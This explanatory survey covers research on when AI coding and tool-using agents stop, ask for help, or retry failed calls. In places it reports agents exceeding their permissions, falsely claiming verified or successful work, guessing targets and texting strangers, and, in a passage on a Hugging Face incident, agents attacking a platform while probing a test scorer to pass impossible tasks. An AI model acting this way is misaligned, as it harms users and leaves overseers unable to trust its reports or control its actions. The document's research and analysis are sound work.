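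LangChain's built-in limits can leave a similar gap. According to a reply in the forum thread on loop prevention, developers can limit tool calls or model calls, either per run or across a whole conversation. By default, when an agent reaches its tool-call limit, the harness returns an error and lets the model continue. A model that ignores errors could therefore keep trying to call the tool indefinitely, using one model call each time. To prevent this, the developer has to limit model calls too, or choose the setting that ends the run.

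The harness can also loop without any decision by the model. Wu Long's *Five Hundred Copies of the Same Message in Your Agent's Brain* describes two bugs in OpenClaw that appeared when model providers kept refusing requests. In one, the harness added the user's message to the history again with every retry, so after 500 retries the model received 500 copies. In the other, the harness switched from one model to another once a second without end, and restarting it didn't help. A limit on the model's turns wouldn't stop either loop, because the model completes no turns while its provider refuses requests.

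## Do agents stop when the evidence says they should?

A loop detector can miss an agent that keeps finding new ways to upload a company's report after the regulator has suspended the company's account. The agent is better placed to stop, because it has read the suspension message and could conclude that only the regulator can lift the suspension.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can tell from the evidence that they should stop, and whether they then do. They built their benchmark, ImpasseBench, by taking solvable tasks, adding a fault to the agent's environment, and marking the step at which the agent had seen enough to recognise the fault. Their term "evidence-action gap" refers to the mismatch between what an agent's observations show is still possible and what the agent does next.

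### Twelve faults in 102 repair tasks

In each of the 102 tasks, the agent has to fix a bug in one of ten real Python projects. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run commands and edit files. It ends the run by declaring the task complete and stating whether it has verified the repair, so an agent that can't finish can still stop and report that the repair is unverified. The harness stops the run after 80 steps, or after three replies in a row without a tool call.

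The researchers ran every task without a fault and then with each fault that applied to it. The twelve faults fall into four groups.

| Group | Faults | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent faults | Read-only file system, full disk, unreadable source code, write-protected source code, missing software package, lost connection to the sandbox | Check for a way to recover, then report what outside help is needed |
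| Limits on testing | Unreadable tests, damaged Python installation, connection lost after an edit | Save the useful changes and say that they are unverified |
| Temporary faults | A version-control command that fails once, a sandbox that fails twice | Retry and carry on |
| Task mismatch | The reported bug is already absent | Check, then report the mismatch |

Because the tasks include both temporary and persistent faults, an agent that gives up at the first error fails the tasks with temporary faults, and one that never gives up fails those with persistent faults.

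Chen and colleagues tested eight models on every combination of task and fault, once with the basic tools and once with an extra tool for asking a human for help. This produced 19,371 runs.

### When an agent has seen enough

For each fault, the researchers wrote a card that lists the errors and checks that together count as sufficient evidence. The agent never sees the card. A program compares each tool call and its result with the card and marks the first step at which the agent has met all the requirements. The program uses fixed rules rather than a language model's judgement.

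Sometimes a single error is enough evidence for an agent to stop. For example, the message "Read-only file system" shows both that an edit failed and why. If the system only denies permission to edit a file, the evidence is enough once the agent also sees that another user owns the file, or tries to change the permissions and fails. If a software package is missing, the agent also needs to have tried to install it and failed.

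The rule for a lost connection is weaker. The program counts the evidence as sufficient after three failed calls in a row, because in the temporary version of this fault the connection fails twice and then recovers. But an agent doesn't know that the temporary fault ends after two failures. Outside the experiment, a client would also get three quick connection errors from a service that will be back in ten minutes. Chen and colleagues say the threshold is a rule for their experiment, not a general limit on useful retries.

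The missing package may not belong among the persistent faults. In a later experiment on other tasks, one model solved 46 of the 90 tasks that had this fault and a known result, without ever asking for help. It solved about half of its tasks when nothing was wrong, so the missing package barely lowered its success rate. But this fault accounts for only 6% of the runs in the persistent group, so it has little effect on the main results.

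### What agents did next

With the basic tools, agents facing a persistent fault gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs. They needed 7.5 steps on average, then made another 38.9 tool calls. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of the evidence being complete, and 34.0% used the whole budget. These averages cover runs with and without the extra tool in which the agent gathered sufficient evidence. Across all runs with a persistent fault, the harness cut off 33.5%.

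The budget was large enough, since the harness cut off only 1.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary one. Agents also had a way to stop, and 51.1% of runs with a persistent fault ended with an honest report that the repair was unverified. In some runs, agents exceeded their permissions, always after the evidence was complete.

After losing the connection to the sandbox, agents persisted in different ways. Kimi K2.5 made about 71 further calls per run, and 79% of them exactly repeated an earlier one. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about 74 further calls per run, but only 6% were exact repeats. A detector that looks for identical calls would soon have caught Kimi but missed most of Haiku's calls.

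Agents did much better with temporary faults, responding as required in more than 90% of runs. This is the only group in which the right response is to keep going. Agents did worst when the reported bug was already absent. They said so and left the code unchanged in only 11% of those runs.

Chen and colleagues also write that agents claim successes the record doesn't support, but they checked too few claims to show how often this happens. In 5,674 runs, the agent said it had verified its repair. The researchers found support for 37 of these claims and evidence against 17, and left the other 5,620 unresolved.

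### Better programmers don't always stop sooner

The next table lists the models by how many tasks they solved when there was no fault. The other columns cover persistent faults, and the number of further calls comes from runs without the extra tool.

| Model | Tasks solved with no fault | Further calls after sufficient evidence | Runs cut off without the tool | Runs cut off with the tool | Runs in which the agent used the tool |
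|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 10.5 | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 56.2 | 41% | Under 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 59.5 | 49% | 12% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 66.0 | 90% | 26% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 67.9 | 87% | 14% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 21.9 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 14.6 | Under 1% | 0% | 20% |

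The two strongest models and the two weakest almost never used up the budget, while the four in between often did. Programming ability therefore doesn't explain the differences. Models from the same company behaved alike, and Chen and colleagues suggest that each family responds in its own way when it gets stuck. That is plausible, but only three of the five families had more than one model in the test.

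The overall 34% rate of exhausted budgets also depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. The GPT and Qwen models almost never exhausted their budgets, while Haiku and Kimi did so nearly 90% of the time. Even the models that stopped by themselves made at least ten more calls, on average, after they had enough evidence to stop.

### A tool for asking a human

The extra tool ends the run and files a ticket in which the agent describes the fault, the evidence, what it has tried, the help it needs and when work can resume. The agents were also told to use the tool for persistent faults they couldn't fix themselves.

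With the tool, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of further calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The share that ended within ten steps of sufficient evidence rose from 20.3% to 45.7%. Agents acted sooner once they had the evidence, but they still took 7.5 steps to gather it, so they weren't diagnosing the fault any faster.

This is a large effect for such a small change, especially since agents could already stop honestly without the tool. One possible reason is that the basic tools only let an agent stop by declaring the task "complete", which doesn't fit a repair it hasn't made. The new instruction explicitly allowed agents to hand the task over. The researchers added the tool and the instruction together, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

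Some agents kept retrying despite evidence that they should stop. After a lost connection, Kimi made about 45 more calls with the tool available, and more than 80% of them were exact repeats.

### Handing off too soon

Making it easier to ask for help can also lead to premature handoffs. In the temporary sandbox fault, two calls fail and the rest work. In 10 of 816 runs with the tool, the agent handed off the task without changing any code, although it could have continued. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi.

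All ten agents encountered the fault while using the file editor. Terra handed off in 9 of the 15 runs in which the editor failed first, and in none of the 87 in which a command failed first. In 14 other runs across both models, agents carried on after an editor failure. They produced a repair in all 14, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. In ten of these 14 runs, the agent never went back to the editor and made its changes from the command line. A rule requiring agents to repeat a failed call before asking for help would therefore be too narrow, because another way to reach the same goal may work just as well.

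Ten runs is a small number compared with the hundreds of exhausted budgets the tool prevented, but the harms and benefits fell on different models. Terra had never used up its budget, so the tool saved it only about nine calls per run with a persistent fault. The tool also led Terra to abandon 9 of its 102 runs with a temporary sandbox fault. If an agent meets temporary faults much more often than persistent ones, the saved calls might not be worth the abandoned runs.

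### Reminding an agent of what it has seen

Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only a fifth of the runs where it needed help. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to its harness to look for patterns in the agent's calls and their results. For example, if the system denies an edit, a later listing shows that the administrator owns the file, and the system then refuses a permission change, the monitor sends the agent one message with all three observations and a prompt to consider what it can still do. The monitor also supplies a partly completed ticket. The agent still decides whether to continue, stop or ask for help.

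The researchers tested the monitor on 102 new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software repair benchmark. In every run, Qwen had the tool for asking a human for help, and in half of them it also had the monitor. If Qwen asked for help, a script removed the fault and Qwen continued with its remaining steps. The table gives the number of runs out of 102 for each fault.

| Fault | Asked for help without monitor | Asked for help with monitor | Solved without monitor | Solved with monitor |
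|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only file system | 2 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Full disk | 3 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Write-protected source code | 4 | 79 | 2 | 43 |
| Unreadable source code | 12 | 51 | 4 | 26 |
| Lost connection to the sandbox | 62 | 59 | 32 | 26 |

Overall, requests for help rose from 16.3% of runs to 42.5%, and solved tasks rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Qwen solved about half of the tasks it received help on, with or without the monitor, so the improvement came from asking more often. Most of the improvement was on the two faults involving file permissions.

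The monitor made no difference after a lost connection because the researchers designed it not to send reminders about connection errors. They reasoned that repeated connection failures alone don't show whether an outage is lasting or temporary. An agent that can't reach a regulator's web service has the same problem, so a monitor of this kind wouldn't help it much.

The experiment also can't show whether a monitor would restrain a model like Haiku or Kimi, because Qwen used up its budget in only one run even without the monitor. Qwen tended instead to stop without asking for the help it needed. On tasks with no fault, it solved 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. This missed a preset target for showing that the monitor did no harm, but no reminder appeared in any of those runs, so reminders can't have caused the difference.

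In another test, the harness itself retried failed calls up to twice, after waits of one and two seconds. It repeated a call only if it was on a short list of safe queries. Otherwise, it ran a harmless command to check whether the sandbox was back. The harness recovered from every temporary sandbox fault, but so did Qwen without these retries, and the number of solved tasks didn't improve.

### What handoff reports leave out

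A handoff is useful only if the recipient can act on it. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rate 3,149 tickets from runs with persistent faults. It rated 74.1% as giving the recipient enough information to begin and the rest as needing important clarification.

Nearly all the tickets fully described the fault, the help needed and the conditions for resuming work. But the agent's account of its own progress was incomplete in 35.7% of them. Agents often left out what they had already changed, whether they had tested it or what remained to be done. An employee who takes over a failed filing from such a ticket knows that the account is suspended but not whether an earlier upload went through.

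Models that ask for help more often don't necessarily write better tickets. Kimi filed a ticket in 82% of its runs with a persistent fault, but only 53% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in 20% of runs, and 87% were sufficient.

These ratings came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also one of the models tested and received the highest score, although it couldn't see which model had written each ticket. The researchers haven't compared its ratings with people's. The ratings also cover only whether the information is present, not whether it is true.

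### Other tests find both kinds of mistake

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AgentAbstain*, that agents often fail to recognise when they should stop. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or a tool that fails, so that the agent should complete one and refuse or ask about the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

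The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. As in ImpasseBench, how well a model held back was largely independent of how well it solved tasks. Some agents also recognised the problem too late. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and only then find that it can't book the replacement.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is surprising, because in ImpasseBench it used up the budget in 41% of runs where the fault was persistent and it had only the basic tools. When it also had a tool for asking for help, it did so in under 1%. How well a model stops therefore depends a great deal on the task and the options its harness gives it.

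*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) covers tasks for which agents lack a necessary capability. GPT-5.5 did best but wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases on average. Qwen models did so much more often, although the two Qwen models in ImpasseBench usually stopped well before the limit.

On long tasks that agents can complete, stopping too soon is often a bigger problem than continuing too long. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents handle long cases on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared that it had finished while required work remained, and 219 reached the limit on actions. The proportions varied by model. Gemini 3.7 Flash never reached the limit in its 87 incomplete runs, while Inkling used all its actions in 54% of its runs.

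The reviewers in that study also checked how often agents wrongly claimed success, which Chen and colleagues couldn't establish. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome. The reviewers agreed only moderately on how to classify the summaries, so the exact figure is uncertain.

*SkillHorizon* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that stopped earliest in ImpasseBench, failed 855 of 1,050 long tasks. In 746 of those failures, the model ended the run itself by submitting a final answer. In one case, it completed 11 of 81 required pages and stopped after using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. Its results on the same tasks changed markedly when it ran in a different harness.

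Sol's runs in ImpasseBench could therefore be short partly because it stops readily in general, and not only because it reads the evidence well. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Sol could also tell when to go on, at least on short tasks. It solved the most tasks when there was no fault, and with the basic tools it did just as well after a temporary fault.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives agents 90 minutes for each of 46 long programming tasks. In 79% of unresolved runs, the agent was still working when time ran out. This may not be over-persistence, because the tasks are solvable and the agents may have been making progress.

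### Does training to finish tasks cause over-persistence?

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. Their experiments don't test this, because they compare models and tools, not training methods. Developers commonly train coding agents to complete tasks, yet the share of runs that exhausted their budgets in ImpasseBench ranged from zero to 90% across models. Adding the tool and its instruction prevented most of these runs from exhausting their budgets, without any retraining. Completion training may make agents more persistent, but other parts of their training and the way the harness presents their options must matter too.

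Chen and colleagues cite the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, as a prominent example of agents pushing past their limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of them had already recognised that their tasks were impossible but were looking for a way to pass anyway.

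OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence among four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around a broken or impossible task in ways it hadn't intended. This supports a link between persistence and training, though the fault OpenAI found was that training rewarded the wrong kind of success.

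Studies that compare agents before and after training give mixed evidence. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Most of the benefit came from persisting over many steps and recovering from errors, but the benefit could shrink or reverse when the agent had a tight budget. This suggests that training builds persistence and that this persistence is often useful.

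*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports experiments that replaced an agent's task partway through. In all three environments tested, ordinary reinforcement learning made agents more likely to continue with actions that suited the old task. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports that small models didn't reliably learn to judge their own progress when training rewarded only the final outcome. Both results fit the explanation, but neither study measured whether agents stop when a fault persists.

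The examples an agent learns to imitate also affect how long it keeps working. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a small model to copy successful runs by a stronger one. They varied how much of each run it copied, from roughly the first 4,000 tokens to the first 16,000. Going from 12,000 to 16,000 didn't increase the number of successful attempts, but the average successful attempt grew from 10.8 rounds to 12.7, which they call over-persistence. This is better evidence of inefficiency than of failure to stop when the evidence says to, because these attempts all succeeded and every version of the model had copied only completed runs.

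The most direct test comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game where the player must open a locked chest. A key normally works 80% of the time, but in some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. A failed attempt looks the same in both cases.

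If the lock has changed in a share ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures of the key is

ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k).

With ν at 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Switching to the hammer is better once the probability passes about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, in line with the probabilities. Afterwards they chose it 10% of the time after one failure, when retrying the key was sensible, and 77% after two, when it wasn't. Although the training rewarded only success, and the key usually succeeded, it didn't make the models more likely to keep retrying the key after two failures.

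The result changed for models that had seldom seen anyone switch in time. When the games they first learned from showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs taught it. Training made the switch even rarer, because the models almost never tried it and so almost never earned a reward for it. With four to eight times as much training, the models learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs.

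These were tiny models choosing between two tools, so the result may not carry over to large agents deciding whether to ask for help. If it does, the problem is that training seldom counts handing off a task as a success. An agent rewarded only for finished repairs gets nothing for correctly reporting that a folder is read-only, and more training of the same kind would make it less likely to report such problems.

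## Can agents tell which failed calls to repeat?

After a failed call, an agent reads the error and then repeats the call, changes it, waits or stops. Two kinds of failure make this decision hard. A busy service may return an instruction to wait, but the agent may have no way to do so. After a timeout, the agent doesn't know whether the first call took effect, so repeating it could carry out the same action twice.

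### What error messages tell agents to do

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to language models. An MCP server passes the agent's calls to the service and returns the results, including any error messages. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from the source code of 150 popular servers and had coding agents classify them.

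Nearly every message gave a cause, and 949 also suggested a next step. Half of these suggestions suit only some callers. For example, one server's message about a missing login includes a terminal command that a developer can run but an agent with only the server's tools can't. Of the 67 suggestions for credential errors, 62 involved a terminal command, a changed setting or a web page.

Twenty of the 30 suggestions for rate limits were to wait and retry, such as "Wait before retrying." from GitHub's server, but none of the 30 named the call to repeat.

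### One sentence changes whether agents call again

Xu and Wu then tested how agents respond to such messages. They took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use, and replayed each one up to a chosen call. They made that call fail and saved the state of the services. Five OpenAI models then continued from the same saved state, each time with one of six error texts. A task counted as recovered if the services ended in the state the task required.

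The table shows average results for the 24 tasks in which the agent hit a rate limit. All the texts except the first also gave the cause.

| Text the agent received | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| Wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |
| Call a different, wrong tool | 66% |
| Do something that the agent's tools don't allow | 8% |

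With the instruction "Wait before retrying.", 94% of runs ended without a repair, usually without another tool call. A longer version that named the call to repeat raised recovery to between 78% and 99%, depending on the model, although a person would take the two versions as the same advice. Even naming the wrong tool helped, because the agents then repeated the failed call as well.

A suggestion can also stop an agent from making a repair it would otherwise have made. When a login had expired, agents that were told only the cause recovered 82% of tasks by logging in again. Adding the instruction to run a terminal command lowered this to 45%. GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest models in the test, fell from 75% to 6%, although it had a login tool and had used the right credentials earlier in the conversation. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally.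 That fits OpenAI's description of Astra, but all five models tested were OpenAI's.

The text of the error message hardly mattered when the fault was in the call itself, such as a missing field, because the agent could see the fault there. But an agent can learn about a rate limit only from the message.

Smaller open models also tend not to repeat a failed call. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), five of six models repeated a call in at most 37% of cases after a temporary error such as a dropped connection.

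An agent's decision to retry can depend on where the error appears as well as on what went wrong. When Woo and colleagues moved the error out of the tool's result and into a note beside the user's request, the same five models chose correctly almost every time after errors they could fix or retry. This also removed the failed call from the history, which led the sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, to keep calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Even when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again.", it stopped in none of 60 cases. When the note was instead in a new message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60.

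### Calling again is not backing off

Xu and Wu's figure of 88% measures whether agents were willing to call again, not whether they backed off. The agents had no clock, and the test accepted a repeated call immediately, so an agent told to wait a few seconds could only skip the wait or stop. An agent that ignored the rate limit could therefore get full marks.

A real service would probably have refused many of these calls a second time, which also changes how to interpret the 59% recovery rate for "Operation failed." The agents did better with this message than with an accurate one because it hid the reason to wait. A developer who chose error messages by these recovery rates could send more traffic to a service that was already refusing requests.

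*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated clock and counts it as a failure if an agent retries before the time in the Retry-After header has passed. On a task that tests patience with rate limits, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored zero, although GPT-5 completed about 71% of the whole benchmark and GPT-4o only 23%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the more capable models retrying too aggressively. This is one task with models older than those in Xu and Wu's study, so it can't show how current models would do. But it does show that whether an immediate retry is scored as right or wrong can depend on whether the test enforces the wait.

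Giving the model a clock may not be enough. *AgentTime* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents received timestamps and still failed to account for how old their information was. For short waits, a harness can avoid this problem by timing the wait and repeating the call itself.

### Is stopping at a 429 a mistake?

Xu and Wu count it as a failure when an agent stops at a rate limit. But they point out that stopping is also a natural response to code 429 under the web standards, since the code means that the client is sending too many requests. An agent that can't wait helps the service by ending its turn, and it serves the user well enough if it explains when to try again.

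Stopping is a premature handoff, like those in ImpasseBench, if the agent or its harness could easily have waited. Whether to stop therefore depends partly on the length of the wait. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) gives a rule for client software. The client waits exactly as long as the provider asks, or ends the call if that delay is longer than the client's maximum. A shorter wait would only bring another refusal.

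The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) applies a similar rule when a model provider returns a 429:

- If the customer has used up their plan, it never retries on that account. It switches to another account or a backup, or stops.
- If the stated wait is a minute or less, it waits and retries, up to a small limit.
- If the wait is longer, it switches to another model or stops, and tells the user roughly when to try again.

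An agent filing a report with a regulator can't switch to a different regulator. It should wait out a 40-second limit, but if the limit lasts until tomorrow and the report is due tonight, the employee needs to know now. The error message "Wait before retrying." doesn't help the agent choose because it omits the length of the wait. A better message would give both that length and the call to repeat.

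### When the agent changes the request instead

Agents can also respond to an outage by trying something different, which may be worse than repeating the call. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tested models from 2025 on simulated services with realistic faults. In one example, a user asked an agent to play a video on the bedroom television. The agent tried to look up the user's devices, but the database had run out of connections. The agent then guessed device numbers instead of reporting a temporary problem. It sent the play command to one number after another, which on a real system might have turned on a stranger's television.

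In another example, the user wanted to text the last person who had messaged them. The agent's request for ten messages failed, with an error that suggested a request for fewer would work. The agent instead picked the first name in the contact list, texted that person and reported success.

A language model scored seven models from 1 to 5 on how they handled such errors. The models averaged 3.7 when a system had failed completely and 2.8 when the error included a hint about a workaround. Some agents gave up without trying the workaround.

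It isn't always clear what a good workaround would be. When weather data for Paris was unavailable but other regions still worked, the preferred response in the benchmark was to look up somewhere nearby. A model with reasoning turned on suggested Lyon or Marseille, while a similar model without it stopped. But both cities are hundreds of kilometres from Paris, so a user in Paris might have preferred to hear that the data was missing. Changing a request serves the user's goal only if the new result would still be useful to them.

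### How a timeout can produce two orders

Repeating a call after a 429 can't duplicate anything, because the server refused the original call. After a timeout, the server may have already carried out the call, so repeating it could duplicate the action. In their guidance for temporary errors, Woo and colleagues tell the model that a retry "is expected to succeed". They advise giving this guidance only for calls that are safe to repeat, and they didn't measure whether such retries duplicated any actions.

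Suppose an agent orders 20 gas detectors from a supplier. The supplier creates the order and charges the company's card, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent's call times out. If the agent sends the order again, the company pays for 40 detectors.

An idempotency key prevents this:

1. The agent sends the order with a key, such as order-7f3a.
2. The supplier records the key, creates the order and charges the card. The confirmation gets lost.
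3. The agent sends the same order again with the same key.
4. The supplier finds the key in its records and returns the original confirmation without creating a second order.

The key prevents duplicate orders only if the agent includes it in the first attempt, since the supplier can't match a later key to an order that arrived without one. The agent also has to reuse the key exactly, because the supplier will treat a retry that changes order-7f3a to order-7f3a-retry as a new order.

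The supplier has to reserve the key as soon as the request arrives. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) simulates a server that only checks whether it has already recorded the key. The first request passes the check and is then delayed. The retry arrives, passes the same check and creates an order. The first request then resumes without checking again and creates a second order.

Servers also delete old keys. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the longest delay between two attempts must be shorter than the time the server keeps the key. A library that gives up after a minute easily meets this requirement, but an agent may hand a problem to an employee on Friday and resume on Monday. If the supplier keeps keys for 24 hours, the retry will create a second order.

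### When a retry is justified

An agent can't tell from a timeout alone whether a retry is safe, but it can ask whether a retry would be safe in every situation that fits the evidence. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn this into a rule. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence leaves no doubt that the first attempt has ended without effect:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c) [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

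Here a is the proposed retry, o is what the agent has observed, and c is what the service guarantees. W(o, c) is the set of states of the world consistent with o and c. ProtectedReplay means the retry carries a key that the server will honour for this exact operation. Terminal means the first attempt has ended and can't take effect later, and EffectFree means it has had no effect so far. The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ∀ means "for every".

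A rate-limited order passes this test without a key, because the refusal shows that the first attempt had no effect. But the test covers only duplicates, and a retry that passes can still add to an overload, so the agent also needs to wait as long as the service specifies.

Now suppose the order for gas detectors timed out, and the agent looked up the company's recent orders and found nothing. If the lookup can be out of date, the first attempt may have failed for good, may still be running, or may have succeeded without showing up yet. The table shows how many orders the company ends up with in each case.

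| Agent's choice | First attempt failed | Still running | Succeeded, not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with no key or a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave the order unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the original key gives the right result in all three worlds. An unprotected retry works if the first attempt failed, but it is still unjustified because the agent couldn't have known about the failure. Leaving the order unresolved would score perfectly on a test that counts only duplicates, even though the company might never get its detectors. RetryBench therefore scores whether a retry was justified separately from how it turned out.

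### How the name of a key affected one model

Liu and colleagues used the rule to test models on four software tasks, such as publishing a release. In the prompt, they told the model that the lookup could be out of date, gave it the original key, and described how the service used keys. The model then made a single decision.

Some prompts also contained a second key that offered no protection. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely with the original key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried safely in 10 of 40, used the wrong key in 11, and left the other 19 unresolved. The gap was similar with three more phrasings of each kind. Luna retried safely in 113 of 120 decisions with phrasings similar to the first label, and in 27 of 120 with phrasings similar to the second.

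Telling the model to disregard the second key didn't reliably help. With the label "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)", Luna never used the wrong key, but it left 18 of 40 tasks unresolved even though it could have retried safely with the right key.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra made the right choice in all 40 decisions under every wording, so not all models have this weakness. The researchers had turned reasoning off, which may have made Luna easier to mislead. But the situation is realistic, since an agent's history can easily contain keys from other operations.

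Terra did much worse in another experiment, where the prompt left out the guarantees. It received only a timeout, a lookup that found nothing and, in half the cases, a remark that the evidence was weak, and it had no key to use. Across all versions of the prompt, Terra chose an unprotected retry in 358 of 384 decisions, or 93%. None of these retries was justified under the rule. Liu and colleagues don't count them as violations because the prompt never explained that the lookup could be out of date. Real error messages rarely explain this either, so Terra's perfect score may reflect the prompt more than how Terra would behave in practice.

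In this experiment, Terra and an older model, GPT-5.4, retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first option listed. The researchers could not explain why.

### Checking first works until a request is late

RetryBench allows one decision, whereas a real agent can check the result, wait and check again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) gave nine models these options in Limbo, a set of six simulated services for tasks like billing customers and sending email. The agents could also ask a human operator, or finish and list any actions they were unsure about. Limbo recorded every action that took effect, so it could count duplicates even if the agent later reversed them.

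The next table compares two kinds of fault. The middle column covers faults where an immediate check could reveal what had happened, for instance because the service had done the work and only the reply was lost. The last column covers faults where the timed-out request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it.

| Model | Duplicates when a check could settle the matter | Duplicates when the request was still in progress |
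|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% |

The best models don't treat a timeout as proof of failure. They check whether the request ran before retrying it, which works well when that information is available. They also aren't too cautious, since agents completed the task 99% of the time when the request had never run.

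An agent that checks before repeating a call can still duplicate it if the first request goes through after the check. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 posted a product announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. The original then appeared as well. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault and avoided a duplicate by asking the operator instead of posting again.

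Agents that waited longer before repeating the action often waited the wrong length of time. Suppose a Sent folder takes two minutes to update, and an agent's call to send an email times out after 30 seconds. The agent waits two minutes and checks the folder 150 seconds after making the call. But the email didn't leave until 90 seconds after the call, so it won't show up until 210. In Limbo, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then repeated the action created a duplicate. Nearly all of them had a slow lookup like this one.

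Agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check whether a failed call had gone through. Six leading models duplicated 13% of these actions, compared with about 30% of the actions they could check but that had no key. When they couldn't check, they asked the operator in 87% of cases. However, the operator always knew what had happened, and a real colleague might not.

Telling a model that the harness will check before allowing any repeat can have the same bad effect. When Li tested this, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-request cases instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness couldn't detect requests in progress either.

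### The limit on checking

Li proves that better checking can't fully solve this problem. Suppose an action has no key and times out. The request might never run, or it might run after a delay of δ, and any lookup lags behind the actual state by λ.

To always finish the task in the first world within some time T, an agent must resend the request by then. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent will have seen the same evidence in the second world up to that moment, so it will resend the request there too, and the action will happen twice. For example, if an agent always resolves a timeout within ten minutes and its lookup lags by two minutes, it will duplicate any request that takes effect more than 12 minutes after the timeout.

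The agent can avoid this problem only by accepting that it will sometimes leave the task undone, or by getting more information. A colleague may be able to find out what happened, or the service may guarantee a maximum running time for requests. With that guarantee, the agent can wait until both the maximum running time and the lookup's lag have passed, then check once.

Li measured how well waiting works by having the harness hold back repeated requests and check before sending them. Late requests always took 90 seconds in one set of runs and anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The figures show how often agents completed the task without a duplicate.

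| Approach | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per task with the longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides by itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

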